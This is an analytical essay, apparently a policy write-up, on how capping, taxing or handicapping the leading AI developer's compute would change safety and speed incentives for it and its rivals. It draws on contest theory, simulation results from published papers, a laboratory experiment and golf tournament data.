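The example assumes that nobody uses the compute the leader gives up. Suppose instead that the rival acquires the 0.25 the leader loses, so that each has 0.75. Each then spends 0.25 on speed and 0.5 on safety. Total speed rises from 0.473 to 0.5, and the winner's safety effort falls from 0.555 to 0.5. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same direction of change when more firms share a fixed pool, whereas here the same firms share it more evenly. Safety falls much less than when the compute goes unused,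 because the rival spends two-thirds of its larger budget on safety.

### Limiting the leader's speed instead of its budget

The rival in this example responds only to the leader's speed, so a regulator could get the same response without reducing the leader's compute. Suppose the leader keeps its budget of 1 but may spend no more than 0.167 on speed. The rival again cuts its speed to 0.167 and raises its safety effort to 0.333. But the leader now has 0.833 left for safety, and the winner's expected safety effort rises to 0.583, slightly above its level without a cap.

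The gain depends on the leader putting the freed compute into safety. If it used that compute to serve more customers instead, its safety effort would stay at 0.715. The winner's expected safety effort would fall to 0.524 because the less careful firm would win more often, even though neither firm would be less careful than before.

UChicago Harris reports that a firm can sometimes gain by voluntarily committing itself to slower, safer development, provided that its competitors believe the commitment. They should then slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In the example, the leader's best commitment is a small reduction in speed, from 0.285 to about 0.25. This would raise its payoff from 0.431 to 0.433 and the rival's from 0.124 to 0.134. At the regulator's limit of 0.167, the leader's payoff would be 0.417, so it would prefer no limit.

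The result is sensitive to the assumption that a firm's chance of winning is its share of total speed, which gives a slower firm a reasonable chance. If the faster firm always won, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues studied, a leader that slowed to the rival's speed would give up far more. The example also leaves out the harm a firm suffers when its rival causes a disaster, so payoffs are never negative and there is no critical market size.

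### Borrowing the leader's safety research

So far each firm has relied only on its own safety effort. Suppose instead that the leader publishes some of its methods, so that a fifth of its safety effort also protects the rival, and that both firms spend as in the table. Without a cap, the rival has 0.312 from its own effort and 0.143 from the leader's, for a total of 0.455. When the cap reduces the leader's budget to 0.5, the rival loses 0.076 of the leader's contribution and adds only 0.021 of its own, so its total falls to 0.400.

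The rival ends up less safe whenever it can borrow more than about 6 percent of the leader's safety effort. Nobody has measured this fraction for AI companies. It is presumably high for a published training method and close to zero for a test that works only on the leader's own models.

However, a rival that can borrow has less reason to spend on safety itself, so its spending would change. In the next table, both firms adjust their spending. The rival treats the borrowed fifth as a free addition to its own effort, and the leader borrows nothing.

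| Rule | Leader's safety effort | Rival's own safety effort | Borrowed by the rival | Rival's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.698 | 0.269 | 0.140 | 0.408 |
| Leader's budget capped at 0.5 | 0.329 | 0.316 | 0.066 | 0.382 |
| Leader's speed limited to 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.294 | 0.167 | 0.461 |

Even before any cap, being able to borrow reduces the rival's own effort from 0.312 to 0.269. When a budget cap reduces what the rival can borrow, it replaces more than half of the loss with its own effort, so its safety falls by 0.026 instead of 0.055. Under a speed limit, the rival's own effort and the amount it borrows both increase.

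*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm may delay deploying AI to learn from its rivals' experiments. It also finds that the advantage of being first can lead to premature release, and that this is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. A deployment cap on the leader would take away the experience that a cautious rival was waiting to learn from. The rival would have to wait longer or release its own model knowing less, and a strong advantage from being first would favour release.

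### When a weak rule lets one firm lean on another

A safety rule can encourage free-riding. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supply chain in which a *generalist* builds a general-purpose model and a *specialist* adapts it for a particular use. Both firms can make the product safer, and they share the revenue. A regulator may set a minimum safety level for either firm or both.

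The simplest version of the model assumes that safer products earn more and that the cost of adding safety rises with the square of the amount. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns each firm 2, and adding an amount a costs a². With no rule, each firm adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each firm earns 4 − 1 = 3.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 1.8, which it already exceeds. The generalist then adds nothing, because it knows that the specialist will have to reach 1.8 anyway, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8. The generalist's profit rises to 3.6. The specialist has to reach 1.8 alone, which leaves it a profit of 0.36, still better than leaving the market.

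A rule that binds both firms avoids this. If the generalist must reach 1.2 and the finished product must reach 2.4, each firm adds 1.2 units and earns 3.36. Safety and both profits are higher than with no rule. Each firm was willing to do more if the other did the same, and the rule assures each that the other will.

These numbers are for a fixed division of revenue, but Laufer and colleagues also let the firms bargain over it. The effect still occurs in a wide range of their cases, as long as the generalist would have invested something in safety without the rule and the specialist would have made a profit. In one of their numerical examples, with one generalist and three specialists, a safety minimum that applies only to the specialists makes the product less safe in two of the three uses.

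Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, does not find this effect in a model with one provider and several competing customers. There, minimum safety levels raise safety investment, although strict ones reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simple quadratic costs and their less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. Timing may also matter, because Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after investing in safety, and neglecting safety would leave it with a less valuable product to sell. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

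Both papers describe a supplier and its customers, who work on the same product. Rivals are less closely connected, because one developer's safety work helps another only if it transfers. If it does, a rule that guaranteed a large amount of published safety research from the leader would give rivals a similar reason to do less of their own. Under the speed limit in the borrowing example, the rival spends 0.294 on safety, compared with 0.333 when it can borrow nothing. Setting a minimum safety share for the rival too would remove that incentive, but the rule would then no longer apply only to the leader.

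## Raising the leader's price of compute

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give each firm a fixed budget to divide. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) instead let firms decide how much compute to buy, so the firms' safety also depends on the price of compute. They ask whether a government or a cloud company could reduce the risk of disaster by changing that price, either for every developer or for one. A cap on the leader works much like a higher price for the leader alone. The paper does not study caps, and the closest policy it tests is a discount for the weaker firm.

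### How compute becomes performance and safety

A firm buys x units of compute for performance and y units for safety, and pays a price r for each unit. Its performance p and safety s are

p = B × x^β

s = A × y^α / p^θ

B and A measure how productive the firm is at each kind of work, and the exponents β and α set how quickly output grows with compute. If both exponents are 0.5, a firm has to quadruple its compute to double its output. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because the performance of neural networks tends to follow such power laws, though they have less evidence that safety does.

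The remaining parameter, θ (theta), is the strength of the *safety-performance tradeoff*, or how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. At a θ of 0, capability has no effect on how hard a system is to make safe. At 1, a firm that doubles its performance gets half as much safety from the same safety compute, and at 2 it gets a quarter as much. θ can be negative if better performance goes together with safety, as it might for self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were capable and safe.

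Safety is expressed as odds. A safety level of 9 means odds of nine to one that the firm does not cause a disaster, or a probability of 90 percent. A firm's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance. The winner gets a prize of 1, but if there is a disaster nobody gets the prize and each firm pays a cost d. If σ is the probability that no disaster happens, a firm's expected payoff is

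σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + y).

This payoff applies to the main version of the model, where any firm can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race. Two firms that each have a safety level of 9 avoid disaster with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one is 90 percent.

Jensen and colleagues could not solve these equations in general, so they computed equilibria numerically. They accepted a claim if it held at every combination of parameters they tested, so their claims are well-supported patterns rather than theorems. The model also does not allow firms to enter or leave the race, which makes it a poor guide to the effects of a price high enough to drive a firm out.

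### A higher price for every firm

Claim 1 concerns identical firms that pay the same price. A higher price makes them safer if θ is greater than α/β, and less safe if θ is smaller. (Jensen and colleagues put the condition the other way round in their introduction, but their derivation and their plotted example support this version.)

To see why, substitute the first equation into the second:

s = (A / B^θ) × y^α × x^(−θβ)

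If a firm multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, two firms each start with safety odds of 9, and a higher price leads both to halve all their spending.

| θ | Change in safety odds | New odds | Chance that neither firm causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 0.71 | 6.4 | 75% (was 81%) |
| 1 | × 1 | 9 | 81% (unchanged) |
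| 2 | × 1.41 | 12.7 | 86% (was 81%) |

At a θ of 0, the firms lose safety research and gain nothing from weaker systems. At a θ of 2, the weaker systems are so much easier to make safe that the firms end up safer with half the safety compute. Firms would also shift compute towards safety when safety odds fall, because another unit of safety compute is then worth more, and away from it when the odds rise. These shifts make the changes in the table smaller but do not reverse them.

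In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen describes this result as a restatement of the idea that slower AI development may be safer. The argument holds only if safety takes up a growing share of a developer's compute as systems improve. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, and Jensen concedes in an earlier post, *Safety and performance with competing managers*, that the model cannot be used to determine which values are realistic. The best available clue about the exponents comes from experiments, cited by Jensen and colleagues, in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates with size. If α and β are close, the threshold for θ is near 1.

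### A discount for one firm

According to Claim 2, a regulator can push the chance of disaster as close to zero as it likes by making compute cheap enough for a single firm, provided firms lose something in a disaster. The other firms can then no longer compete, so the favoured firm stops worrying about performance and spends its compute on safety. But unless θ is low, a small discount reduces safety, which recovers only when the discount becomes very large.

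Jensen and colleagues add that the result depends on a prize of fixed size. A firm that valued better AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance even after it no longer faced serious competition. The model's equations also imply an exception when θ is 0 and any firm can cause a disaster, because the firms without a discount then remain a danger however far behind they are.

Claim 3 concerns which firm should get a discount when one is more productive, meaning that it gets more performance from the same compute. In the example that Jensen and colleagues plot, one firm is twice as productive as the other, and a discount halves the price. When θ is moderately high, the safest policy is to give the discount only to the more productive firm. When θ is higher still, giving no discount is safest, but a discount for only the more productive firm is still better than one for the less productive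 firm or for both. At low values of θ, the best policy varies, and if any firm can cause a disaster, giving the discount to the less productive firm is better than giving it to the more productive one. If only the winner can cause a disaster, giving it to the more productive firm is better whenever θ is above −1, which covers most plausible cases.

A discount changes the gap between the firms as well as their budgets. At high θ, both firms are reluctant to spend on safety, and a wider lead eases some of the pressure on the stronger one. At low θ, both are willing to spend on safety, but a wider gap pushes the weaker firm to cut corners. The first effect also appears in Armstrong and colleagues' race, where narrowing the lead makes the leader less careful. Jensen's summary adds that a small advantage can be especially dangerous, since a firm only slightly behind may find it worthwhile to trade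 safety for performance.

### From a discount for the rival to a cap on the leader

In this model, capping the leader's total compute has the same effect on both firms' choices as raising the price it pays. The price affects how much compute the leader buys, but not the best way to split a given total between performance and safety. A leader capped at 50 units would therefore divide them just as it would if a tax had led it to buy 50. The rival responds only to the leader's performance and safety, so it would also make the same choices in both cases.

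Judging a cap requires comparing cheap compute for both firms with cheap compute for the rival alone, whereas Claim 3 compares a discount for the leader with a discount for the rival. The next table makes the comparison needed for a cap, using illustrative numbers that are not from the paper. The leader is twice as productive as its rival, α and β are 0.5, A is 10, and a disaster costs each firm as much as the prize is worth. Either firm can cause a disaster. The normal price of compute is 1, and each cell gives the chance of disaster in equilibrium.

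| Who pays double | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 41.9% | 18.8% | 9.2% |
| The leader | 46.3% | 19.3% | 9.0% |
| The rival | 46.8% | 17.9% | 8.2% |
| Both | 51.0% | 18.8% | 8.2% |

Comparisons are meaningful only within a column, because changing θ also changes how difficult safety is overall. Doubling the leader's price cuts its compute by a little under half, so the second row also represents a cap slightly above half of the leader's previous compute.

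Capping the leader makes a disaster more likely when θ is 0 or 1 and slightly less likely when θ is 2. In that last case, raising the price of compute for both firms reduces the risk more. The column for a θ of 1 isolates the effect of the gap between the firms, because raising the price for both changes nothing there. Narrowing the leader's advantage raises the risk by half a percentage point, and widening it lowers the risk by nearly one point. Armstrong and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, but the effect here is far smaller than in their race because a narrow lead has much less influence on the outcome.

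The rival hardly changes its safety effort. Its safety compute falls by 1.5 percent at a θ of 0 and rises by about 4 percent at a θ of 1 or 2, while the leader's falls by 45 to 54 percent. The rival is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a disaster and more reason to invest in safety. But if the leader has become more dangerous, the rival's own precautions are less likely to save the prize, which weakens its reason to invest in them.

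In the middle column, a much stricter cap would eventually reduce the risk again. The risk is still 19.3 percent if the leader pays four times the normal price, but it falls to about 18 percent at sixteen times the price, because the rival is then well ahead and can be more careful. This is a shallow version of the V in Armstrong and colleagues' race. At a θ of 0, the risk does not fall again. A leader with almost no compute would have almost no safety, but it would still be a full source of danger in the model because it cannot leave the race. A real company with so little compute would probably stop building frontier systems, so that result is weak evidence about very strict caps.

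The leader could also respond by improving its algorithms, which a compute cap does not forbid. In Jensen's earlier post, making both firms more productive raises performance and leaves safety unchanged when θ is 0. When θ is above 0, the extra performance would make their systems harder to keep safe.

If the leader researched safety methods that need less compute and shared them, every firm would get more safety for its compute. But firms would lose some of that gain by using part of the saving to compete harder on performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* calls this *risk compensation* and warns that competition can eliminate the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. Risk compensation is less of a problem when firms are already close to the highest performance they can afford, because they have little room to take on more risk.

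### Cheaper compute for rivals

The example holds the rival's price at 1. In a real market, compute that the leader is not allowed to buy is available to others, and it could reach them quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chip owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the compute they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, which could rent the same machines to somebody else.

How far the price would fall depends on the leader's share of the market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. The most capable developer may not be the biggest user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used slightly more compute than Google DeepMind in 2025, and that Anthropic used much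 less than either.

Suppose a regulator halves the compute of a developer that uses 12 percent of the world's supply. Other buyers then have to absorb the freed 6 percent, which raises their use by about 7 percent. If they buy 1 percent more for each 1 percent fall in price, the price falls by 6 or 7 percent. In the example above, a discount of that size for the rival would cancel roughly a third of the cap's small benefit at a θ of 2. At a θ of 0, where cheaper compute makes firms safer, it would undo about a tenth of the cap's harm.

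A US rule announced in November 2026 offers a rough real-world comparison. It requires data centres in third countries to get a licence before they supply large amounts of AI compute to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. Before the rule took effect, data centres in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their spare capacity to American buyers, whom the rule does not restrict. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the hourly rent of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19. Part of the fall may have had other causes, since the price had already been declining during October.

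Rents also fall when a large customer leaves by choice. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen) cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips owned by SpaceX. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants at around $5 an hour, below the market price of $6.53. It had also cut smaller customers' rates for its newer Blackwell chips by 20 to 35 percent.

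Musk, who runs SpaceX, disputes that this is a sign of a weak market. He said that rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips, and that large clusters suitable for training were becoming more expensive, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Musk has an interest in high rents, but there is other evidence that compute is scarce. The price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's older H100 chips rose 60 percent in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. If large clusters are the scarcest kind of compute, a cap on the leader could help its nearest rival more than the average price suggests, because it would free the clusters that the rival has trouble finding.

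### Whether to favour the more careful firm

The leader may also be the developer that worries most about safety. Amodei argues that a careful company does more good when it leads, which would count against capping it. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the more careful firm often makes a disaster more likely, but whether it does depends on what "careful" means.

In Claim 4, a careful firm believes it has to spend a lot to become safe. In the example, the true productivity of safety work, A, is 10. One firm knows this, and the other believes that A is higher. Giving the first firm a discount is safer if the second is wildly overconfident, but giving it to the second may do more good if that firm is only somewhat overconfident. The claim assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, and it fails if any firm can.

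A firm may instead be careful because it expects to lose more in a disaster, which means a higher d. The case for helping the careful firm is then even weaker, since a discount for the *less* careful firm is safer under many of the parameter values tested. The less careful firm reacts more strongly to competition. If its careful competitor gets cheap compute, it reduces safety to keep up, and the competitor may be unable to make up for the loss. If the less careful firm gets the discount itself, it faces less pressure, and the careful firm does not sacrifice much safety to catch up.

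*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, another of Jensen's posts, applies this to higher prices and comes close to the case of a cap on a careful leader. One of its two firms is more productive and fears disaster more. If one firm has to pay more, charging the careful, productive one is safer when θ is low or high, and charging its competitor is safer in a range between. That range narrows as the difference in carefulness grows. These results only compare the two targets. In the first of the post's examples, with α, β and θ all at 0.5, charging either firm more makes a disaster more likely, but charging the careful one raises the risk less.

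Jensen suspects that the result depends on the loser being able to cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, only the winner can cause one, so a firm that has given up is harmless, and a large advantage for the careful firm removes the danger. In Jensen's version, which is closer to today's AI market, the trailing firm stays in the race and takes more risks. Neither version includes the influence that Amodei expects a careful leader to have on competitors.

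A company may also race harder because it considers itself careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies firms that each believe their own system would be safer than a competitor's. This belief adds D × (π_self − π_rival) to the value of arriving first, where D is the loss from a catastrophe and each π is the firm's estimate of the chance that a system is safe. If the loss would be ten times the value of the prize, and a firm puts its own system at 90 percent and its rival's at 80, the belief adds as much value as the prize itself. The paper calls this the Saviour's Trap. Two competitors can both hold this belief, although at most one of them can be right. A rival that believes this would see a cap on the leader as a chance to prevent a catastrophe by getting ahead.

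A regulator would also have to identify the careful firm. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict how often they chose the unsafe option. This is a reason to judge companies by what they do under competition rather than by the attitudes they claim to have, although an attitude to risk is not the same as concern about a shared catastrophe.

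Jensen concludes in the summary that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for firms that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. A regulator could apply the same condition to a cap by raising the limit for a leader that passes an audit. Unlike a fixed limit, this would give the leader a reason to spend its remaining compute on safety.

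## Handicaps and spending caps in winner-take-all contests

When the leader pays more for compute in Jensen and colleagues' model, its rival hardly reacts, because each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. A rival reacts much more strongly in an all-pay auction, where the highest spender always wins and the losers still pay. Economists have used such auctions to study lobbying, sport and research races, and have worked out what happens when an organiser caps or handicaps the strongest contestant. Most of this work is about how to make contestants spend more. That may be the wrong goal for an AI race, since developers could be spending the money on speed.

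### Why the weaker contestant holds back

Suppose winning is worth 10 to the leader and 4 to its rival. Each decides how much to spend without seeing the other's choice, and neither gets its money back. The difference in values can also represent a difference in ability, because a leader that valued the prize at 4 but got 2.5 times as much speed for its money would choose the same speeds.

In equilibrium, both contestants choose their spending at random, because neither can settle on a fixed amount. If the leader always spent 1, the rival would spend slightly more and win. The leader would then top that, and so on until the rival gave up at 4. But once the rival gave up, the leader would cut its spending to almost nothing, and the rival would start competing again.

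A contestant is willing to randomise only among amounts that pay equally well, and this determines the probabilities. The rival never spends more than 4, so the leader can be sure of winning by spending just over 4, which leaves it with 6. Every amount b that the leader uses must also be worth 6:

10 × (probability that the rival spends less than b) − b = 6

The probability is therefore 0.6 + b/10. The rival spends nothing 60 percent of the time, and otherwise any amount from 0 to 4 is equally likely. Since staying out is one of the rival's choices, everything it does must be worth 0:

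4 × (probability that the leader spends less than b) − b = 0

That probability is b/4, so the leader is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 4. On average the leader spends 2 and the rival 0.8, and the leader wins 80 percent of the time.

Economists call the rival's low spending the *discouragement effect*. A contestant that will probably lose saves money by not trying, and the stronger one can then spend less too. If both valued the prize at 10, each would spend 5 on average. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader that is far ahead can be careful.

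### Leaving the leader out

An organiser who wants high spending may therefore prefer to exclude the strongest contestant. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) called this the exclusion principle in *Rigging the lobbying process*. In their model, a politician collects money from lobbyists competing for a favour, and may collect more by shutting out those who value the favour most.

If a third contestant values the prize at 3.5, it spends nothing while the leader is present, and total spending stays at 2.8. Without the leader, the two remaining contestants are nearly equal. The original rival spends 1.75 on average, more than double what it spent before, and the third contestant spends 1.53, for a total of 3.28. A regulator who removed the leading AI developer from the race might get the same result if two close competitors remained, but not if only one did, because it would have nobody to race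 against.

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, found that the politician does better by keeping the strongest bidder but requiring it to win by a margin. If the leader has to outspend its rival by 3, the rival behaves exactly as before and the leader adds 3 to whatever it would have spent. The leader's average spending rises from 2 to 5, and it still wins 80 percent of the time.

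A fixed delay on the leader's releases would work in much the same way if higher spending speeds up development. The leader would have to be faster than the rival by the length of the delay, so it would race harder to make up the time, while the rival would not. If the required margin were 8, which the leader is not always willing to make up, the leader would stay out of the contest half the time and the rival's average spending would fall to 0.2.

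### A cap on everyone and a cap on the leader

Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that a spending limit applied equally to every contestant can increase total spending. With a cap of 1.9 and a coin toss to settle ties, both contestants spend exactly 1.9. The rival matches the cap because an even chance at a prize worth 4 is worth 2, which is more than the 1.9 it spends. The cap raises total spending from 2.8 to 3.8.

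This happens for any common cap between 1.4 and 2. A lower cap reduces total spending, and one between 2 and 4 leaves both averages unchanged. A common cap can also attract new contestants. With the third contestant present and a cap of 1.1, all three can spend 1.1, for a total of 3.3. Che and Gale note that limits on research spending could therefore raise total research spending and lead to an innovation sooner.

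The result depends on how ties are resolved. If the leader won every tie, perhaps because customers stay with the company they know, the common cap of 1.9 would cut the rival's average spending from 0.8 to 0.18 and the total to 1.63. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, shows that caps have the expected effect when ties go to the stronger bidder.

A cap on the leader alone is a case of unequal caps. *Allocation Games with Caps* (Hart, 2016) solves all-pay auctions with unequal caps and finds that such caps can raise total effort significantly. Szech points out that a stricter cap on one bidder is similar to a common cap with the other bidder winning every tie, because the less restricted bidder can always spend slightly more than the stricter cap. Her formulas therefore cover a cap on the leader alone, with the rival winning ties.

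Suppose the leader may spend no more than 3. By spending 3 itself, the rival is now certain to win, which leaves it with 1. Every amount it uses must also be worth 1:

4 × (probability that the leader spends less than b) − b = 1

The leader therefore spends nothing 25 percent of the time, and otherwise any amount from 0 to 3 is equally likely. It can no longer be sure of winning, and its expected payoff is 0:

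10 × (probability that the rival spends less than b) − b = 0

In 70 percent of contests, the rival spends exactly 3 and wins. In the other 30 percent, it spends less than 3, with an average of 1.5. Its overall average is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 2.55, more than three times as much as without the cap.

For any cap m below 4, the same steps give an average of m²/8 for the leader and m − m²/20 for the rival.

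| Rule | Leader's average spending | Rival's average spending | Total | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2.00 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 80% |
| Both capped at 1.9 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 3.80 | 50% |
| Leader capped at 3.9 | 1.90 | 3.14 | 5.04 | 19% |
| Leader capped at 3 | 1.13 | 2.55 | 3.68 | 11% |
| Leader capped at 2 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 2.30 | 5% |
| Leader capped at 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.3% |

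The rival's spending jumps as soon as the cap binds, because it can now spend enough to guarantee a win. As the cap tightens further, a guaranteed win requires less spending, so the rival spends less. Its spending returns to the original 0.8 only when the cap reaches about 0.83, roughly a fifth of the most the leader would otherwise have spent. Any looser cap that still binds makes the rival spend more than it would without a cap. Total spending falls below its original level sooner, at a cap of about 2.4, because the leader spends much less.

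### How much depends on the highest spender winning

The table shows a suspiciously large jump between a cap of 4, which has no effect, and a cap of 3.9, which makes the leader go from usually winning to usually losing. The effect of a real cap is unlikely to depend so sharply on its exact level. It does in the model because even the smallest advantage in spending decides the contest.

In a *lottery contest*, a contestant's chance of winning is its share of total spending. With prize values of 10 and 4, the uncapped leader spends 2.04 and the rival 0.82, almost the same as in the all-pay auction, but a cap has much smaller effects. If the leader spends x, the rival's best response is to spend 2√x − x. This peaks at 1 when the regulator caps the leader at 1, and falls back to 0.82 under a tighter cap of about 0.33. A cap on the leader therefore raises the rival's spending by at most about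 a fifth, compared with a fourfold rise in the all-pay auction, and total spending always falls.

In this lottery contest, slowing the leader makes the rival speed up while the leader spends more than 1, and slow down once the leader spends less than that. A slower leader is easier to catch, so the rival is less likely to give up, but it also needs less speed to compete. In the lottery-style illustration with fixed budgets, the rival slowed slightly when the leader did, because the two firms valued the prize equally and neither was initially discouraged.

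An AI race probably lies between an all-pay auction and a lottery, depending on how decisive a small lead is. The rival responds to a mild cap in the same direction in both contests, so the direction of the response seems safer to rely on than its size.

Kaplan and Wettstein raised another theoretical objection to Che and Gale's result in 2006, arguing that a cap does not raise total spending if contestants can exceed it at a cost. Many compute rules might work this way, because a developer can rent chips abroad or improve its algorithms.

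### Head starts and handicaps

A regulator who wants to narrow the gap can also change how the contest counts effort. *Favoritism in asymmetric contests* (Kirkegaard, 2012) distinguishes between a *head start*, which adds a fixed bonus to one contestant's score, and a *handicap*, which reduces a contestant's score by a fixed percentage. Gale and Stegeman's required margin is a head start for the rival.

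Suppose a handicap halves the score the leader gets from each unit of spending. The leader then behaves like a contestant that values a unit of score half as much. In the all-pay auction, its average spending doubles to 4, which leaves its average score at 2. The rival's average spending also doubles, from 0.8 to 1.6, because it has a better chance of winning. If the score measures speed, the leader is as fast as before and the rival is twice as fast. Doubling the leader's costs would have the same effect on both speeds, whereas a cap slows the leader down.

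The example assumes that each contestant knows how much the other values the prize. When values are private, Kirkegaard finds that a head start for the weaker contestant raises total effort, but a handicap on the stronger one may not. An earlier draft, Kirkegaard (2009), explains that a weak contestant that values the prize highly already tries very hard to make up for its weak position, and wins more often than is best for total effort. Handicapping its opponent makes this worse. The handicap helps when the weak contestant values the prize less, because it then wins too seldom. Either effect can be larger, so a handicap can raise or lower total effort.

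If the two contestants are very unequal, total effort may be highest when the weaker one gets both a head start and a handicap. The head start keeps it competing, and the handicap stops it from winning with too little effort.

*Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (2018) finds that head starts raise total spending more than handicaps do in an all-pay auction, but less in a lottery contest.

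### What the prize rewards

These models treat effort as something the organiser wants. Whether more effort is good for AI safety depends on what wins the prize.

If the prize goes to the fastest developer, capping the leader's spending at 3 raises the rival's spending on speed from 0.8 to 2.55. The model doesn't include safety effort, but the rival could take some of the extra 1.75 from safety research. In that case, a mild cap on the leader would make the rival both faster and less careful.

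Now suppose the prize goes to the developer with the best safety work. Che and Gale's examples of prizes include government contracts and licences, and a government could award either on the basis of safety. A cap on the leader's total compute would also limit how much it could spend on winning such a prize. If that limit is 3, the rival's safety effort rises from 0.8 to 2.55, and the total rises from 2.8 to 3.68. These increases, which were a concern when the developers competed on speed, are a reason to favour the cap when they compete on safety.

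Even so, total safety effort might be the wrong measure. If only the winner's system matters, the relevant figure is the winner's spending, which averages 2.27 without a cap. Capping the leader at 3 raises that average to 2.66. A common cap of 1.9 raises total effort but lowers the winner's average spending to 1.9.

A regulator running a safety contest would have little reason to limit anyone's safety work. It could instead change the scoring rule in one of two ways, both of which, unlike a cap, keep the leader's effort high. Counting the leader's safety effort at half its value would raise the leader's average to 4 and the rival's to 1.6. Requiring the leader to be safer than the rival by a margin of 3 would raise the leader's average to 5 and leave the rival's at 0.8.

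The commercial AI market mostly rewards capability and speed, and to some extent reliability. A licence would also have to be valuable enough to compete with those rewards, and the government would need a way to measure safety that developers could not game.

### A laboratory test of caps

Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, tested these predictions with 240 participants at the University of Bonn. In each round, a strong player, who would get 180 units of experimental money for winning, faced a weak player, who would get 60. Both the winner and the loser paid their bids. Each participant played 20 rounds in each role against changing opponents, and four of the 40 rounds counted for real money.

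The experiment had five versions, each with 48 participants. In one, the cap was too high to matter. The others combined a cap of 29 or 53 with different rules for ties. The next table gives average bids in the later rounds of each role, after players had had time to learn, with predicted bids in brackets.

| Cap and tie rule | Strong player's bid | Weak player's bid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective cap | 33.3 (30.0) | 12.4 (10.0) | 45.7 (40.0) |
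| 29, even chance in a tie | 25.2 (29.0) | 20.2 (29.0) | 45.4 (58.0) |
| 53, even chance in a tie | 35.2 (30.0) | 17.5 (10.0) | 52.8 (40.0) |
| 53, weak player wins five ties in six | 25.7 (33.3) | 26.1 (47.0) | 51.9 (80.3) |
| 53, weak player wins every tie | 27.0 (23.4) | 31.2 (45.2) | 58.2 (68.6) |

The discouragement effect appeared as predicted. Without an effective cap, weak players bid just over a third as much as strong ones. The strict common cap raised weak players' average bid from 12.4 to 20.2, but strong players cut their bids by more than the theory predicts, and total spending did not change.

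The last version most resembles a cap on the leader alone. It raised the weak players' average bid to 31.2, about two and a half times its level without an effective cap. Theory predicts a rise of four and a half times. Strong players bid less. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues conclude that caps did not raise total spending significantly, but their appendix reports a p-value of 0.006 for the difference in total spending between this version and the one without an effective cap. Each version had only six independent groups of players, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

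Players also departed from the theory in ways that matter for a real race. Under the strict common cap, 22 percent of the weak players' bids were zero, although bidding the cap would have paid better. Strong players sometimes bid zero too, which was a mistake. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues attribute this to limited reasoning about what an opponent will do. Bids also depended on the previous round, whereas the theory assumes independent random choices. Companies' responses might be closer to the predictions if companies are more consistent than students playing for about 18 euros, but the experiment can't show whether they are.

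### Golf with and without Tiger Woods

Professional golf offers a test outside the laboratory. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown 2011) compared golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who was then far better than anyone else. According to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of the business school where Brown worked, Woods finished 2007 with more than twice as many world ranking points as his closest rival.

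Brown studied every PGA Tour event from 1999 to early 2010, as Sports Illustrated (2010) reports. When Woods played, other golfers' first-round scores were about 0.2 strokes worse on average, and their tournament scores were 0.8 strokes worse. The effect varied with how well Woods was playing, which is consistent with golfers trying less hard when they had less chance of winning. Brown estimated that their reduced effort earned Woods nearly $6 million in extra prize money, according to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011).

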